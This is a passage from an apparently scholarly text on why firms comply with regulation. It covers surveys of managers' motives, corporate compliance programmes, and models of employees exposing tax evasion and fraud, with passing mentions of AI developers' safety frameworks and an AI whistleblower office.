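Rorie and colleagues tested the theory on American managers and professionals with environmental responsibilities. They wrote to 7,292 people, and 717 logged in to the survey, about 12% of those the letters reached. Each respondent read short scenarios in which a manager ignored a regulator's order to comply, broke the rules on labelling hazardous waste, or released a toxic substance into a river at well above the permitted level. Respondents then estimated the chance that they would do the same. In 38% of the answers, they put the chance at 10% or more.

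Respondents who thought people should obey a law even when it conflicts with their own sense of what is right were less likely to say they would ignore an order, but no less likely to say they would mislabel waste or release a toxin. Rorie and colleagues conclude that fairness and legitimacy matter only when managers deal directly with regulators. If so, legitimacy would have the least effect on firms that rarely meet an inspector, whose excess compliance is hardest to explain.

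The scenarios also varied who gave the instructions. When a supervisor asked the manager to break the rule, respondents were more willing to break it, by about as much as a belief in obeying the law made them less willing.

But this is a weak test of Tyler's theory. Respondents said whether regulators should treat people fairly, and the survey did not compare those who had been treated fairly with those who had not. Respondents also predicted their own conduct in a hypothetical case, and the 12% who answered the survey may care more about the environment than those who did not.

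### Australian nursing homes

Nursing homes in Australia offered a better test, because inspectors had measured compliance carefully and the managers were easy to identify. After scandals over neglect in the 1980s, the federal government took over most inspections and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and fire safety. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the directors of nursing at 410 homes. Of the homes selected at random, 96% took part. The average home had about 40 employees, and 76% of directors agreed that they had the final say on most important decisions.

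The interviewers asked each director to imagine a home that continually failed six standards. Directors estimated how likely the government was to find out and, if the home had not fixed the problems after a year, how likely each possible sanction was and how bad it would be. The sanctions ranged from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. Braithwaite and Makkai multiplied these answers together for each sanction and added up the results to get the expected penalty as the director saw it. They therefore didn't have to guess the probability of detection from national inspection rates.

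The expected penalty did not predict compliance. Its correlation with the inspectors' ratings was −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It predicted compliance no better among directors who owned the homes they ran, in homes run for profit, or among directors with little belief in the standards. Directors who thought the state government was likely to catch them complied slightly more, but the correlation was 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in compliance between homes.

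Braithwaite and Makkai then divided the standards by how much they cost to meet, since fear should matter most where the costs and benefits of violating are close. Apart from the effect of state detection, only five of 174 possible effects were statistically significant, fewer than the nine or so expected by chance.

Felt duty predicted compliance a little better. Directors who believed more strongly in the standards tended to run homes that inspectors rated somewhat higher. But the measure of belief combined how desirable and how practical directors thought each standard was. A director in a modern building may call a fire-safety standard practical because the building already meets it, so the score partly reflects how easy it was to comply.

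The directors still seem to have cared about punishment. On average they put the chance of federal detection at 76%, and the chance of then losing all federal funding at 42%. Braithwaite and Makkai thought these estimates unrealistically high. If nearly everyone fears a sanction enough to try to comply, differences in fear will not predict who succeeds. Overestimating these risks could account for much of the average home's score of 26 out of 31, even though it does not explain why some homes did better than others.

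The comparison between fear and duty was also uneven. Some directors told the interviewers that they were guessing at the probabilities, and random guesses weaken any correlation. The belief score combined 62 answers about specific standards, so it was probably more reliable.

### Fairness and praise

In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) tested Tyler's theory using a second round of inspections at 341 of the same homes. They asked directors whether inspectors had listened to them, treated homes consistently, shown no bias and respected their rights, and whether it was easy to get a mistake corrected. They then checked whether homes whose directors felt fairly treated had improved more since the first inspection.

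Directors who thought the process fair were much more satisfied with it (a correlation of 0.54), but their homes did not improve significantly more than others. For each extra point on a ten-point fairness scale, a home's compliance score rose by 0.15 out of 31, with a margin of error from about −0.24 to 0.54. The penalties directors expected again did not predict compliance.

When Makkai and Braithwaite examined each element of fairness separately, only directors' feeling of having had some control over the process was associated with improvement. They doubt that these directors had simply talked inspectors into higher ratings, because independent raters who visited the same homes agreed closely with the official inspectors.

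Praise had a clearer effect than fairness. Homes improved more when their inspectors reported often giving credit for good work, and each point on the praise scale added about 0.62 to the compliance score. Praise works through a social motive, the wish for an inspector's approval, which the expected-penalty model leaves out. But the estimate for fairness is so imprecise that fairness could have an effect almost as large as that of praise.

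The follow-up also shows how easily a firm can lose any sense of obligation an inspector creates. Between the two inspections, which were mostly 18 to 20 months apart, 103 of the 341 homes changed directors. A new director has no memory of the inspector's fair treatment and may not share the old director's view of the rules.

### Farmers, builders and boatyards

Felt duty appears more important in studies involving the political scientist Peter May. *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001) found that normative and social motives raised Danish farmers' compliance as much as calculated ones did. *Compliance Motivations* (May, 2004) found that good intentions and a sense of obligation were also important in how homebuilders respond to building codes. Many farmers and small builders pay for compliance themselves, so their answers are harder to dismiss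 as managers' willingness to spend shareholders' money.

May also surveyed boatyards and marinas in California and Washington State, for the same 2004 EPA workshop as Earnhart's study of chemical plants. Both can pollute the water, but the authorities treated them differently. Boatyards needed permits and received inspections. Most marinas had only to follow official guidelines if they chose to, though a spill could still bring a fine. May sent questionnaires to 421 facilities, and 49% replied. He compared 53 regulated boatyards with 104 marinas that had no permit:

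| | Boatyards | Marinas |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected in the past five years | 91% | 0% |
| Average share of recommended practices adopted | 78% | 64% |
| Operators who called water quality a top priority | 31% | 18% |
| Operators who called themselves leaders on water quality | 25% | 12% |

Felt duty may explain why the marinas adopted most of the recommended practices without inspections, but 6% of them had received a fine, warning or other sanction, and operators might have expected stricter rules if they did nothing. May calls this kind of regulation "quasi-voluntary" for that reason. Some practices may also attract customers, who tend to like clean water.

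To separate the motives, May asked operators how much they feared legal liability, fines, new requirements and embarrassing media coverage. He measured felt duty by whether they agreed that facilities like theirs had a civic duty to address water quality and to report spills. Both fear and duty mattered. But May counted fear of embarrassment as a fear of punishment, and another researcher might have called it a social motive. Such choices partly determine how much each kind of motive seems to matter.

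These studies all find that some managers act on a sense of duty, but fear mattered at the boatyards and hardly at all in the nursing homes. Perhaps nursing home directors were so sure of detection that small differences in fear had no effect. Rorie and colleagues cite May's 2005 comparison of farmers, homebuilders and marine facilities as one of the studies in which deterrence matters only in certain settings.

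### Problems with asking managers

Few managers will tell a researcher that they have no duty to report an oil spill. If nearly all of them claim to feel one, researchers cannot tell from the answers who would report a spill even if doing so hurt them or their firm. Anonymity helps only a little, because people also like to think well of themselves.

A stated sense of duty may also result from compliance rather than cause it. A boatyard owner who has spent heavily on a filter has reason to call the decision a civic duty, even if a threatened fine prompted it. The nursing home interviews took place after inspectors' first ratings, so a director whose home had done well may have come to think the standards reasonable.

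In a large company, the person who answers the questionnaire may be an environmental manager who cares about pollution but does not control the budget. The answers then describe the wrong person's motives. The nursing home study largely avoided this problem by choosing organisations with a single powerful manager, but its results may not apply to a company with several layers of management.

Even an honest answer from the right person doesn't show how strong the motive is. A manager may sincerely feel obliged to obey and still break the rule when complying costs enough. To compare m with g, we need to know how much profit the manager would give up to comply, and none of these surveys measured that.

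### Letters from the tax authority

Tax authorities can test motives without asking about them by sending different letters to randomly chosen taxpayers and recording what they pay. In the experiments with Uruguayan firms and Bavarian church members, mentioning audits raised payments, but moral appeals in Bavaria generally had weak effects.

These results suggest that a tax authority sending a single letter should probably mention audits. They are weaker evidence of how many people already feel a duty to pay. A taxpayer who learns from a letter that an audit is likely can act on it the same day, but a letter is unlikely to change a long-held moral view. Someone who already feels obliged to pay, like the church members who paid in full without enforcement, will also not pay more after a reminder.

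The experiments also leave large companies mostly untested. In a small shop, the person who reads the letter also decides what to declare, but a multinational may pass the letter to a tax department that already knows the audit risk.

The EPA waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In another paper for the EPA workshop, Paul Stretesky compared 59 companies that had reported their own violations of the Clean Air Act with 59 that the agency had caught. Companies were more likely to report themselves if inspectors often visited their industry in the region, so at least some of this apparent honesty was probably a response to the risk of detection. Larger companies were also much more likely to report themselves, perhaps because they can afford to look for violations.

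### How enforcement can weaken felt duty

If managers resent the way a regulator treats them, tougher enforcement could reduce compliance. The employer from the first section could save $10,000 a year by leaving machines unguarded and faces an expected penalty of $375, so he complies only if his sense of duty is worth at least $9,625 to him. Suppose it is worth exactly that, and the regulator doubles the number of inspections, which raises his expected penalty by $375. If the extra visits annoy him enough to reduce the value of his sense of duty by more than $375, or about 4%, he will take the guards off.

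Tyler expects something like this to happen, because people who are coerced infer that the authorities do not trust them. Winter and May found that coercion by inspectors could backfire among Danish farmers. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of an American nursing home trade association, who said that a manager who resents a fine will pay it by cutting spending on patients' food and then blame the regulator. A trade association has an interest in discouraging fines, but it is plausible that a manager could pass the punishment on to patients in this way.

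A good deal of evidence also suggests that ordinary enforcement does not weaken people's sense of duty. Winter and May found that a formal inspection style helped up to a point, and they see their results as a challenge to the view that legalistic enforcement is harmful and flexible enforcement better. *Regulatory enforcement and compliance* (May and Winter, 1999), an earlier study of the same Danish rules, found that agencies' enforcement choices mattered more than the style of individual inspectors. The boatyards, which had permits and inspections, took more care than the marinas. Audit threats did not significantly change what people paid if they were already paying the church tax in full, though some of them should have paid less if the threats had badly damaged their sense of duty.

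It is unclear whether inspectors' threats led to violations in the farm study. Inspectors may threaten farmers because they have already refused to cooperate, so threats and violations could occur together even if the threats did no harm. Overall, the evidence gives regulators a reason to avoid needless hostility, but little reason to inspect less.

### Whether others comply and whether the rule makes sense

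Managers feel less obliged to follow a rule if others ignore it. The political scientist Margaret Levi calls this contingent consent, meaning that people accept a burden as long as they regard the overall bargain as fair. May's paper on marinas, written for the EPA, reviews earlier research and lists conditions for felt duty, including reasonable rules, trust in the agency that issues them, and the belief that others are doing their part.

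Boatyard operators complained to May that regulators had singled them out while city storm drains and factories did far more harm. If they were right, a boatyard that spent money on cleaner practices would have little effect on the bay, and its owner could reasonably ask why the duty fell on him. This doubt about fairness has nothing to do with profit, so it can weaken m even in a business with no competitors.

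Where firms do compete, unpunished violations by rivals also raise g, so felt duty may fail just when complying becomes more expensive. Fining a rival can help with both problems. Enforcement and felt duty therefore often support each other, which a researcher will miss by splitting compliance into separate shares for fear and duty.

Felt duty also depends on what the rule requires. A care home manager can see why a resident should not be left lying in wet sheets, and would probably object even without a regulation. A requirement to file a form has less moral force, so obedience depends more on respect for the authority that imposes it. Permits can help by specifying exactly what a business's duty involves. May found that permits drew operators' attention to problems they might otherwise have overlooked.

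### Knowing the rule and being able to follow it

Managers must know about a rule before any of the three motives can lead their firm to follow it. A farmer who does not know the limit on spreading manure cannot weigh a fine, the neighbours' opinion or his conscience against the cost of obeying it. Winter and May found that awareness of the rules was a critical factor in farmers' compliance. Marinas that had received information or education also adopted more of the recommended practices than other marinas, though operators who already cared about water quality may have been more likely to seek out that help.

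Capacity also limits what felt duty can achieve. Older nursing homes had significantly lower ratings, and Braithwaite and Makkai suggest that this is because old buildings are harder to keep within fire and safety standards. The age of the building predicted compliance better than almost any of the directors' beliefs about sanctions. A conscientious director in an old building may therefore have a lower rating than an indifferent one in a new building, so judging directors' sense of duty by their ratings can be misleading.

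Governments can sometimes give firms the means to comply. About 31% of the marinas had received financial help, mainly grants to install equipment for pumping sewage out of boats. A grant will do more than a moral appeal or a larger fine for an operator who already wants to stop the sewage but cannot afford the pump.

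## Compliance departments and management systems

The owner of a small marina can read a new rule and change how the yard works the same day, but in a large company the people who learn of a rule are rarely the people whose work has to change. Large companies therefore employ staff to connect the two groups, and the procedures, audits and reporting channels these staff run make up the compliance function.

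### From a new rule to a changed decision

Suppose a government requires chemical plants to test every pressure-relief valve once a year. A company's lawyers have to decide what the rule covers, such as whether it includes spare valves that the plant hardly uses. The compliance staff then make someone at each plant responsible for the tests and train the technicians. Later, an auditor checks whether the tests took place. If she finds untested valves, she tells the plant manager, and if he does nothing, she tells senior executives or the board. Someone with enough authority then has to stop the production line until technicians have tested the valves.

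*Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a review of the research, likens such systems to a firm running its own inspection and enforcement. Internal inspectors can visit far more often than public ones, and they can penalise the person responsible. If a plant manager can increase his bonus by $4,000 by skipping tests to save money, a government fine may have little effect on his decision because the company would pay it. But if there is a 30% chance that an internal audit will expose him and cost him $20,000 in pay, his expected loss is $6,000, which is more than the bonus, so he orders the tests.

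Audits also correct mistakes made earlier in the process. If interpretation, assignment and training each go right 90% of the time, the technicians test the valves in 73% of cases. If auditing, reporting and stopping work are equally reliable, they correct 73% of the remaining cases, and the total rises to 93%. If any one of those last three steps is missing, the total stays at 73%.

### Where the process fails

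If a compliance officer reports only to the head of a division, the head may keep bad news about that division from reaching the board. The US sentencing guidelines for organisations therefore call for whoever runs the programme day to day to have direct access to the board. After the 2008 financial collapse, RAND held a conference on how government could empower chief ethics and compliance officers, so their access and authority were evidently still a concern 18 years after the guidelines took effect.

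A compliance officer's access to the board is of little use if the board listens but does not act. An officer who can advise against a product launch but cannot delay it has to persuade people who lose money every day they wait. The same question of who can stop a release applies to AI developers' safety frameworks.

Pay can also make the process ineffective. If the plant manager's bonus for meeting his production target were $30,000 instead of $4,000, an expected loss of $6,000 would no longer deter him. Even a certain audit wouldn't deter him unless the company also raised the penalty.

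Paper compliance, in which forms are signed but the required work isn't done, is the failure hardest to see from outside. An auditor who checks the forms instead of the equipment will miss it. Volkswagen had a compliance function while it was cheating on emissions tests. In *Testing Compliance*, Garrett and Mitchell (2021) use the term "hope-based compliance" for insiders' and outsiders' habit of assuming that a programme works without testing it.

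Even audits that regulators demand may not give them much assurance that a company's compliance system works. Parker's *Regulator-required Corporate Compliance Program Audits* (2003) examined audits at Australian companies that had allegedly broken the law and had promised regulators that they would improve. The audits seemed to help mainly by making managers review what they were doing, which led to better compliance.

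### Why firms build them

American law rewards firms for having a programme. Under the sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1991, a court sets a base fine according to the seriousness of the crime and multiplies it by a range that depends on a "culpability score". A firm starts with five points. It gains points for such things as managers' involvement or obstructing justice, and loses three for an effective compliance programme. For a base fine of $10 million and no aggravating factors, the ranges are:

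| Credit | Score | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $10–20 million |
| Effective programme | 2 | $4–8 million |
| Reporting the crime early, cooperating and accepting responsibility | 0 | $0.5–2 million |

A compliance programme reduces a firm's penalty less than reporting a crime early does, but a firm can report early only if it finds out about the crime, and a working programme makes that more likely.

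Courts almost never grant the programme discount. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a history by the commission that writes them, reports that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 received it. The discount's expected value is also small. For a firm with a 1% yearly chance of conviction, a discount of $6–12 million is worth $60,000–120,000 a year, which might pay for one compliance officer.

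The larger reward probably comes before sentencing, when prosecutors decide whether to charge the firm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to consider whether a programme was effective at the time of the offence and whether it is effective when they make their decision. Their assessment can affect the form of the settlement, the size of the penalty, and whether the firm must accept an outside monitor. A firm can therefore gain from building a programme even after it has been caught. Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential* reports that a department official at a March 2026 conference advised companies to start improving as soon as they understand what went wrong, without waiting for settlement talks.

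Some firms are required to have a compliance programme. Since fiscal year 2000, American courts have ordered about a fifth of convicted organisations to set one up. In Australia, a firm accused of breaking competition or consumer law can offer the regulator, the ACCC, a court-enforceable undertaking, and the ACCC reviews the firm's compliance programme as part of the agreement.

Customers and insurers can also ask for evidence of a compliance programme, and an official standard makes this easier. The OECD's *Corporate anti-corruption compliance drivers, mechanisms and ideas for change* dates global standards for anti-corruption compliance to 2016, when ISO 37001 appeared. Once most large firms in an industry have a programme, a firm without one looks careless, so the remaining firms tend to adopt one too.

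Companies are fairly open about complying to avoid sanctions and damage to their reputation. NYU's *A Reflection on the OECD's Report (Part I)* (2025) describes case studies in which many firms treated anti-corruption compliance this way, tailoring their programmes to the applicable law and judging them by how far they reduced the risk of enforcement.

### Specialists with a stake in compliance

Compliance staff have interests of their own. Suppose a firm could earn $1 million from a sales practice, but there is a 10% chance that a court will find it illegal, which would cost the firm $5 million. The expected cost is $500,000, so risk-neutral owners would go ahead. The compliance officer gets no share of the million and may lose her job if the court rules against the firm, so she advises against it. If the managers take her advice, the firm over-complies, since the practice was probably legal.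 Her caution then has the same effect as a sense of duty, though it may come entirely from concern for her career.

Some evidence suggests that specialists exaggerate legal risk. In 1992 the sociologist Lauren Edelman and two colleagues compared the advice to employers about wrongful dismissal lawsuits in American professional journals with what courts were doing, and found that the journals greatly exaggerated the threat. Personnel managers and lawyers gain if employers think they need more advice. The compliance profession has also grown quickly. The Ethics and Compliance Officer Association, an American body, had 19 members in 1992 and more than 1,200 in 2012.

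But a compliance officer also depends on executives for her budget and her next promotion, which could lead her to read a rule leniently. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how vague the rule is and who gets blamed afterwards. Staff in the same organisation may also disagree about the regulator. Garry Gray and Susan Silbey, who observed safety practices at several sites for a 2014 article, found that people described the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuously they dealt with it.

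### Do programmes reduce violations?

It is difficult to tell whether a compliance programme works, because a good one uncovers violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden and so may raise the firm's count of recorded violations. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, notes that managers struggle to assess the returns on their own compliance spending, and that prosecutors and courts have the same difficulty from outside the firm.

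We cannot tell from the American sentencing data alone whether compliance programmes prevent offences. Of the convicted organisations, 89.6% had no programme, and Grilli and colleagues suggest that the lack of an effective one may contribute to prosecutions. But 70.4% of the offenders had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms seldom have formal programmes whether or not they break the law. We would also need to know how many similar firms without a programme were never convicted.

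Huang used the commission's data to examine the narrower question of whether a programme protects a firm that has already been convicted. Firms with programmes had fewer counts of conviction and shorter probation. They paid lower fines only during the Biden administration, and for some other outcomes the effect was weak or reversed. So programmes may give some legal protection, but data on convicted firms cannot show how many crimes programmes prevent.

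Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen surveyed 999 of Australia's largest businesses by number of employees, most of which had not been convicted of anything, about how they dealt with competition and consumer law. In *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* (2006), they examined how far these firms had put in place the kind of system the regulator wanted. In *Corporate Compliance Systems: Could They Make Any Difference?* (2009), they used the survey to test whether firms with a formal system managed compliance better in practice. Those firms did, to some extent, but managers' commitment, oversight and resources also mattered.

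As in the surveys of felt duty, respondents may have wanted to look good. If they exaggerated both their systems and their practice, the two would appear correlated even if they were not. The survey also measured how firms managed compliance, and a well-managed firm may still break the law. Causation could run in either direction, because managers who care about the law are more likely to set up a system.

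*Compliance Management Systems* reviews research from several fields and similarly finds that firms with certain types of system have fewer violations and manage risks better, but that the effects appear "rather modest". It adds that large organisations generally also need managers with suitable attitudes, a supportive culture and good information technology.

### The case that programmes are cosmetic

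Kimberly Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that compliance programmes may be largely for show. American law reduces or removes a firm's liability if it can show that its programme is "effective", but courts and regulators cannot easily judge effectiveness, especially after something has gone wrong. They look for signs such as a code of conduct or a training course, which any firm can buy. A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy these, keep breaking the law, and face a smaller penalty when it is caught.

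In the expected-penalty model, a cosmetic programme lowers the penalty, F, without improving conduct. Suppose a violation gains the firm $300,000 and carries a 5% chance of a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $500,000, so the firm complies. If a cosmetic programme costing $50,000 would cut the penalty to $4 million, the expected penalty falls to $200,000, and the firm makes $50,000 by buying the programme and breaking the rule. In that case, the law would have caused the violation by reducing the penalty for firms that have a programme.

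Krawiec points out that honest firms lose too. Even if they already comply, they have to buy the same expensive structures as everyone else or risk harsh treatment after an accidental violation. She accepts that most managers are probably sincere, but she objects to making liability depend on compliance programmes when there is so little evidence that they deter misconduct.

Edelman's work explains how courts might come to accept such programmes. US anti-discrimination law did not at first specify what employers had to do, so employers adopted grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies to show they were complying. As these became common, people inside organisations began to treat having them as compliance, and eventually judges did too. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations the law is supposed to govern end up shaping what it means.

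*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on a structure's existence without examining how it worked.

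That result may instead reflect judges who had already decided that the employee's case was weak and mentioned the grievance procedure as one more reason, in which case deference did not decide the outcome. Either way, employers' lawyers will read the opinions and learn that a written procedure helps in court.

### When firms keep their promises

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel had already offered a partial answer in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), which followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these facilities had reported themselves under the EPA's policy of reduced penalties and committed to self-policing. Short and Toffel examined which of them went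 on to improve.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were much less likely to follow through.

Close monitoring helped facilities keep their promises to self-regulate, but explicit threats didn't, which seems odd if firms respond only to expected penalties. One explanation is that threats lead some facilities to make promises they don't intend to keep, while routine inspections prompt the others to follow through. Short and Toffel think self-regulation can draw on firms' sense of duty but cannot replace deterrence. A plant that volunteers a promise may already have been planning to improve, so their data can't fully separate the effect of promising freely from the kind of facility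 that chooses to do so.

In a 2011 companion study, the same two researchers found that agencies shifted inspections away from facilities that had reported their own violations. Those facilities did improve on average, so the agencies' trust seems to have been justified at the time. But if firms keep their promises to police themselves partly because regulators are watching, an agency that rewards self-policing with fewer inspections may gradually undermine it.

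In another article, Parker and Nielsen reported that firms that saw the Australian regulator as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair had better attitudes towards complying, but only a minority of businesses saw it as the kind of responsive regulator the theory recommends.

### A motive or a channel

*Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026) finds that compliance departments mostly focus on the areas that regulators and prosecutors focus on. Organisations have almost uniformly adopted programmes where enforcement has been significant, as in bribery, money laundering, antitrust, privacy and cybersecurity, and many programmes at large firms expressly tolerate some misconduct. If these departments were an independent motive for compliance, they should concentrate on whatever does most harm or poses the greatest risk to the firm. Their actual focus is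 what we would expect if their main job is to turn the company's expected penalty into instructions for people who would never pay the fine themselves.

A compliance department can serve other motives equally well. Managers at the most committed pulp mills acted on that commitment through staff training and internal audits, and a company that fears for its reputation can use the same tools. The specialists' own caution adds some compliance that the owners did not ask for, though probably not much, and only as long as executives keep paying the specialists and taking their advice.

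The compliance department may contribute to excess compliance mainly by working between inspections. Managers' fear fades within a year or two of a fine, but an annual audit continues until someone cancels it. Some of the firms that had stopped asking whether a violation would be profitable may have stopped because a procedure no longer left that decision to managers.

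## Engineers, scientists and other employees who enforce rules from inside

Procedures still depend on the people who carry them out. If the manager of a chemical plant wants to skip the yearly valve tests, he needs a technician to sign a form saying they were done. She can refuse, argue with him, put her objection in writing, resign, or report the plant to the regulator.

If she refuses to sign, the manager has to find someone else. If she objects by email, the email proves that he knew about the danger. Courts tend to punish knowing violations more severely, so the email raises the penalty if a valve later fails. If she resigned, the plant would lose a trained technician, but it would also lose the person most likely to object next time. As the first section noted, she can also raise m by persuading the manager and p by reporting the plant, and even the possibility of a report raises p.

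### The employee-exposure model

*Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) models tax compliance when an employee might reveal the firm's evasion. The model starts with a firm whose employees can all commit to never revealing it. Such a firm pays no tax, because hiding another dollar of wages gives everyone more to share and adds no risk.

Real employees can't bind themselves like this. A large firm also needs accurate records to run its business, so many people inside know the true figures even if the tax authority receives false ones. Any of them may reveal the truth because of a quarrel with the boss, a bad conscience or a simple mistake. If each of N informed employees has a probability e of doing so, and they act independently, they all stay silent with probability (1 − e)^N. The chance of exposure is therefore

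1 − (1 − e)^N.

If each informed employee independently has a 1% chance of revealing a secret in a given year (e = 1%), the chance that at least one does so that year is 4.9% with five informed employees, 39.5% with 50 and 99.3% with 500. A secret known to five people for ten years is as likely to get out as one known to 50 people for one year.

If the fine is half the evaded tax, the firm stops cheating once the chance of exposure reaches two-thirds, as in the simple tax model in the first section. At e = 1%, a firm would switch from hiding everything to hiding nothing once it had 110 informed employees. Large firms might therefore pay their taxes even where auditors are rare and fines are low, because the tax authority can rely on tips from employees.

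Some of the evidence fits this explanation. When Danish authorities audited firms at random, they found less evasion at firms with more employees. Kleven and colleagues also cite an American estimate that people evade 56% of the tax on income that nobody else reports to the government, but less than 5% when employers, banks and others report most of the income.

### Secrecy, loyalty and shared silence

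The numbers above depend on how many employees know about the cheating, and managers can control that. Kleven and colleagues consider a firm where each employee knows only whether the firm has under-reported his or her own pay. That firm can under-report pay for a few employees and report the rest correctly. With the same fine, e = 1% and equal salaries, it does best by hiding the pay of 47 people, whether it employs 200 or 20,000. Kleven and colleagues think large firms evade tax in roughly this way, through illegal shelters that only a few key accountants understand.

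Loyalty makes employees less likely to report violations, because people who like their colleagues, or worry about what would happen to them, will tolerate more before they speak up. Owning shares in the company has a similar effect, because shareholders lose money when a scandal breaks.

Loyalty and share ownership also undermine the assumption that employees act independently. If the share price is soaring, or if the company has just fired someone for speaking, everyone has a reason to keep quiet at once. Suppose that half of all workplaces are so fearful that nobody will ever talk, and that in the other half each employee has a 2% chance of talking. The average is still 1%, but the chance of exposure is very different:

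| Informed employees | Independent, e = 1% | Independent, e = 0.1% | Half of workplaces silent, average e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% | 50.0% |

Shared silence removes most of the protection expected from a large group, though it makes little difference in a small one. Adding more people doesn't help when employees are afraid to speak up.

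Governments can encourage employees to report violations by paying for information. The American tax authority offers whistleblowers 15–30% of the revenue it recovers in cases worth more than $2 million. Japan lets laid-off workers claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid the contributions, and officials use the claims to find the employers who cheated.

### Are firms law-abiding by default?

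The legal scholar Wei Cui thinks this approach starts from the wrong question. In *Taxation without Information* (2017), he points out that governments have seldom relied on whistleblowers and that, in American tax history, payments to them were small and rare, so he finds it implausible that whistleblowing made modern taxation possible. He also notes that Kleven and colleagues never specify how many employees a firm needs before cheating becomes infeasible, and that Volkswagen and Wells Fargo committed large frauds despite their size.

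Cui argues that most firms comply with tax law without weighing whether to cheat. People form a firm to profit from a particular business, and they need law to settle how employees, lenders, investors and suppliers will divide the proceeds. They keep honest books partly to check that each is getting their share. A firm that already depends on contract, company and employment law will normally obey tax law too, so the occasional violation is what needs explaining. Cui calls firms "sites of social cooperation under the rule of law". He makes exceptions for very small firms, firms set up to commit fraud, and uncompetitive firms that have to cheat to survive.

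The history of American taxes gives some support to his view. Companies had to pay corporate income tax from 1909 and social security tax from 1935, but they did not begin withholding income tax from wages until 1943. If they mostly paid the earlier taxes, something other than reports about employees' wages must have led them to comply. That doesn't rule out the exposure model, though, because a bookkeeper in 1910 could have told the authorities about a second set of books.

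Lederman and Dugan reply in *Information Matters in Tax Enforcement* (2020) that firms are not inherently compliant and comply more where individuals report on them. In a blog post about the article, *New Paper on Tax Enforcement and Corporate Malfeasance*, Lederman argues that cheating is riskier when more people have to collude, since any of them may defect. That would explain why large firms generally comply better than small ones, a pattern Cui accepts. But Lederman adds that large firms also face more regulation and oversight, so the pattern can't show how much of the difference comes from employees.

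A better test would compare different obligations within the same large firms. If the risk of exposure drives compliance, firms should cheat more where only a few people know the facts, whereas secrecy should matter much less if firms comply by default. Tax shelters are weak evidence for the exposure explanation because their legality is often unclear, and a manager who would never falsify a payroll may persuade himself that a shelter is allowed.

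Companies with large revenues and very few staff would provide another test. The exposure model predicts they will cheat like small firms, while Cui's account predicts they will behave like other successful companies. Researchers could also study laws that make reporting safer in some states but not in others. Recorded violations may rise at first simply because more people report them, so researchers would need random audits to measure the effect.

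*Dodging the Taxman* examines what firms in Ecuador did when the tax authority told them it had found revenue they had not declared. They declared more revenue, but for each extra dollar they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents, so they paid hardly any more tax. These firms were evidently not honest by default. Better information didn't achieve much either, because the authority could check their revenue but not their costs. But their returns were suspicious, so they may have been less honest than most firms.

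Both accounts may be partly right. If exposure made cheating unprofitable for decades, managers may have stopped considering it, much as the electroplating firms in an earlier section had stopped asking whether a violation would be profitable. Compliance would now be the default, but that might not last if employees could no longer speak up.

### Who exposes fraud

The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they found that employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator responsible for catching such frauds. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more than the SEC.

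In 82% of the cases where a whistleblowing employee's name became public, that person alleged that the company had fired them, driven them out or significantly changed their job. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. The law often applies in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care also differs from those industries in other ways.

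These figures cover only detected frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated how many go undetected by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, an auditor that collapsed in 2002, because those companies then came under unusually close scrutiny. They concluded that about two-thirds of corporate frauds normally go undetected. Large companies have thousands of employees, so if employees acted independently and e were 1%, hardly any widely known fraud would survive a year. Either very few people know about most frauds, or those who know are much less willing to talk than that.

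Better protection should therefore increase reporting. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reaches this conclusion and recommends banning retaliation, ideally with officials enforcing the ban proactively. It is more cautious about rewards. Auditors may not need them, since finding wrongdoing is already their job, and companies might cite a very generous scheme as a reason not to submit to audits.

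### The night before the Challenger launch

Some employees object because their profession expects it. American codes of engineering ethics, for example, require engineers to put public safety first. In the best-known test of this norm, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch of Challenger on 27 January 1986, the day before it flew.

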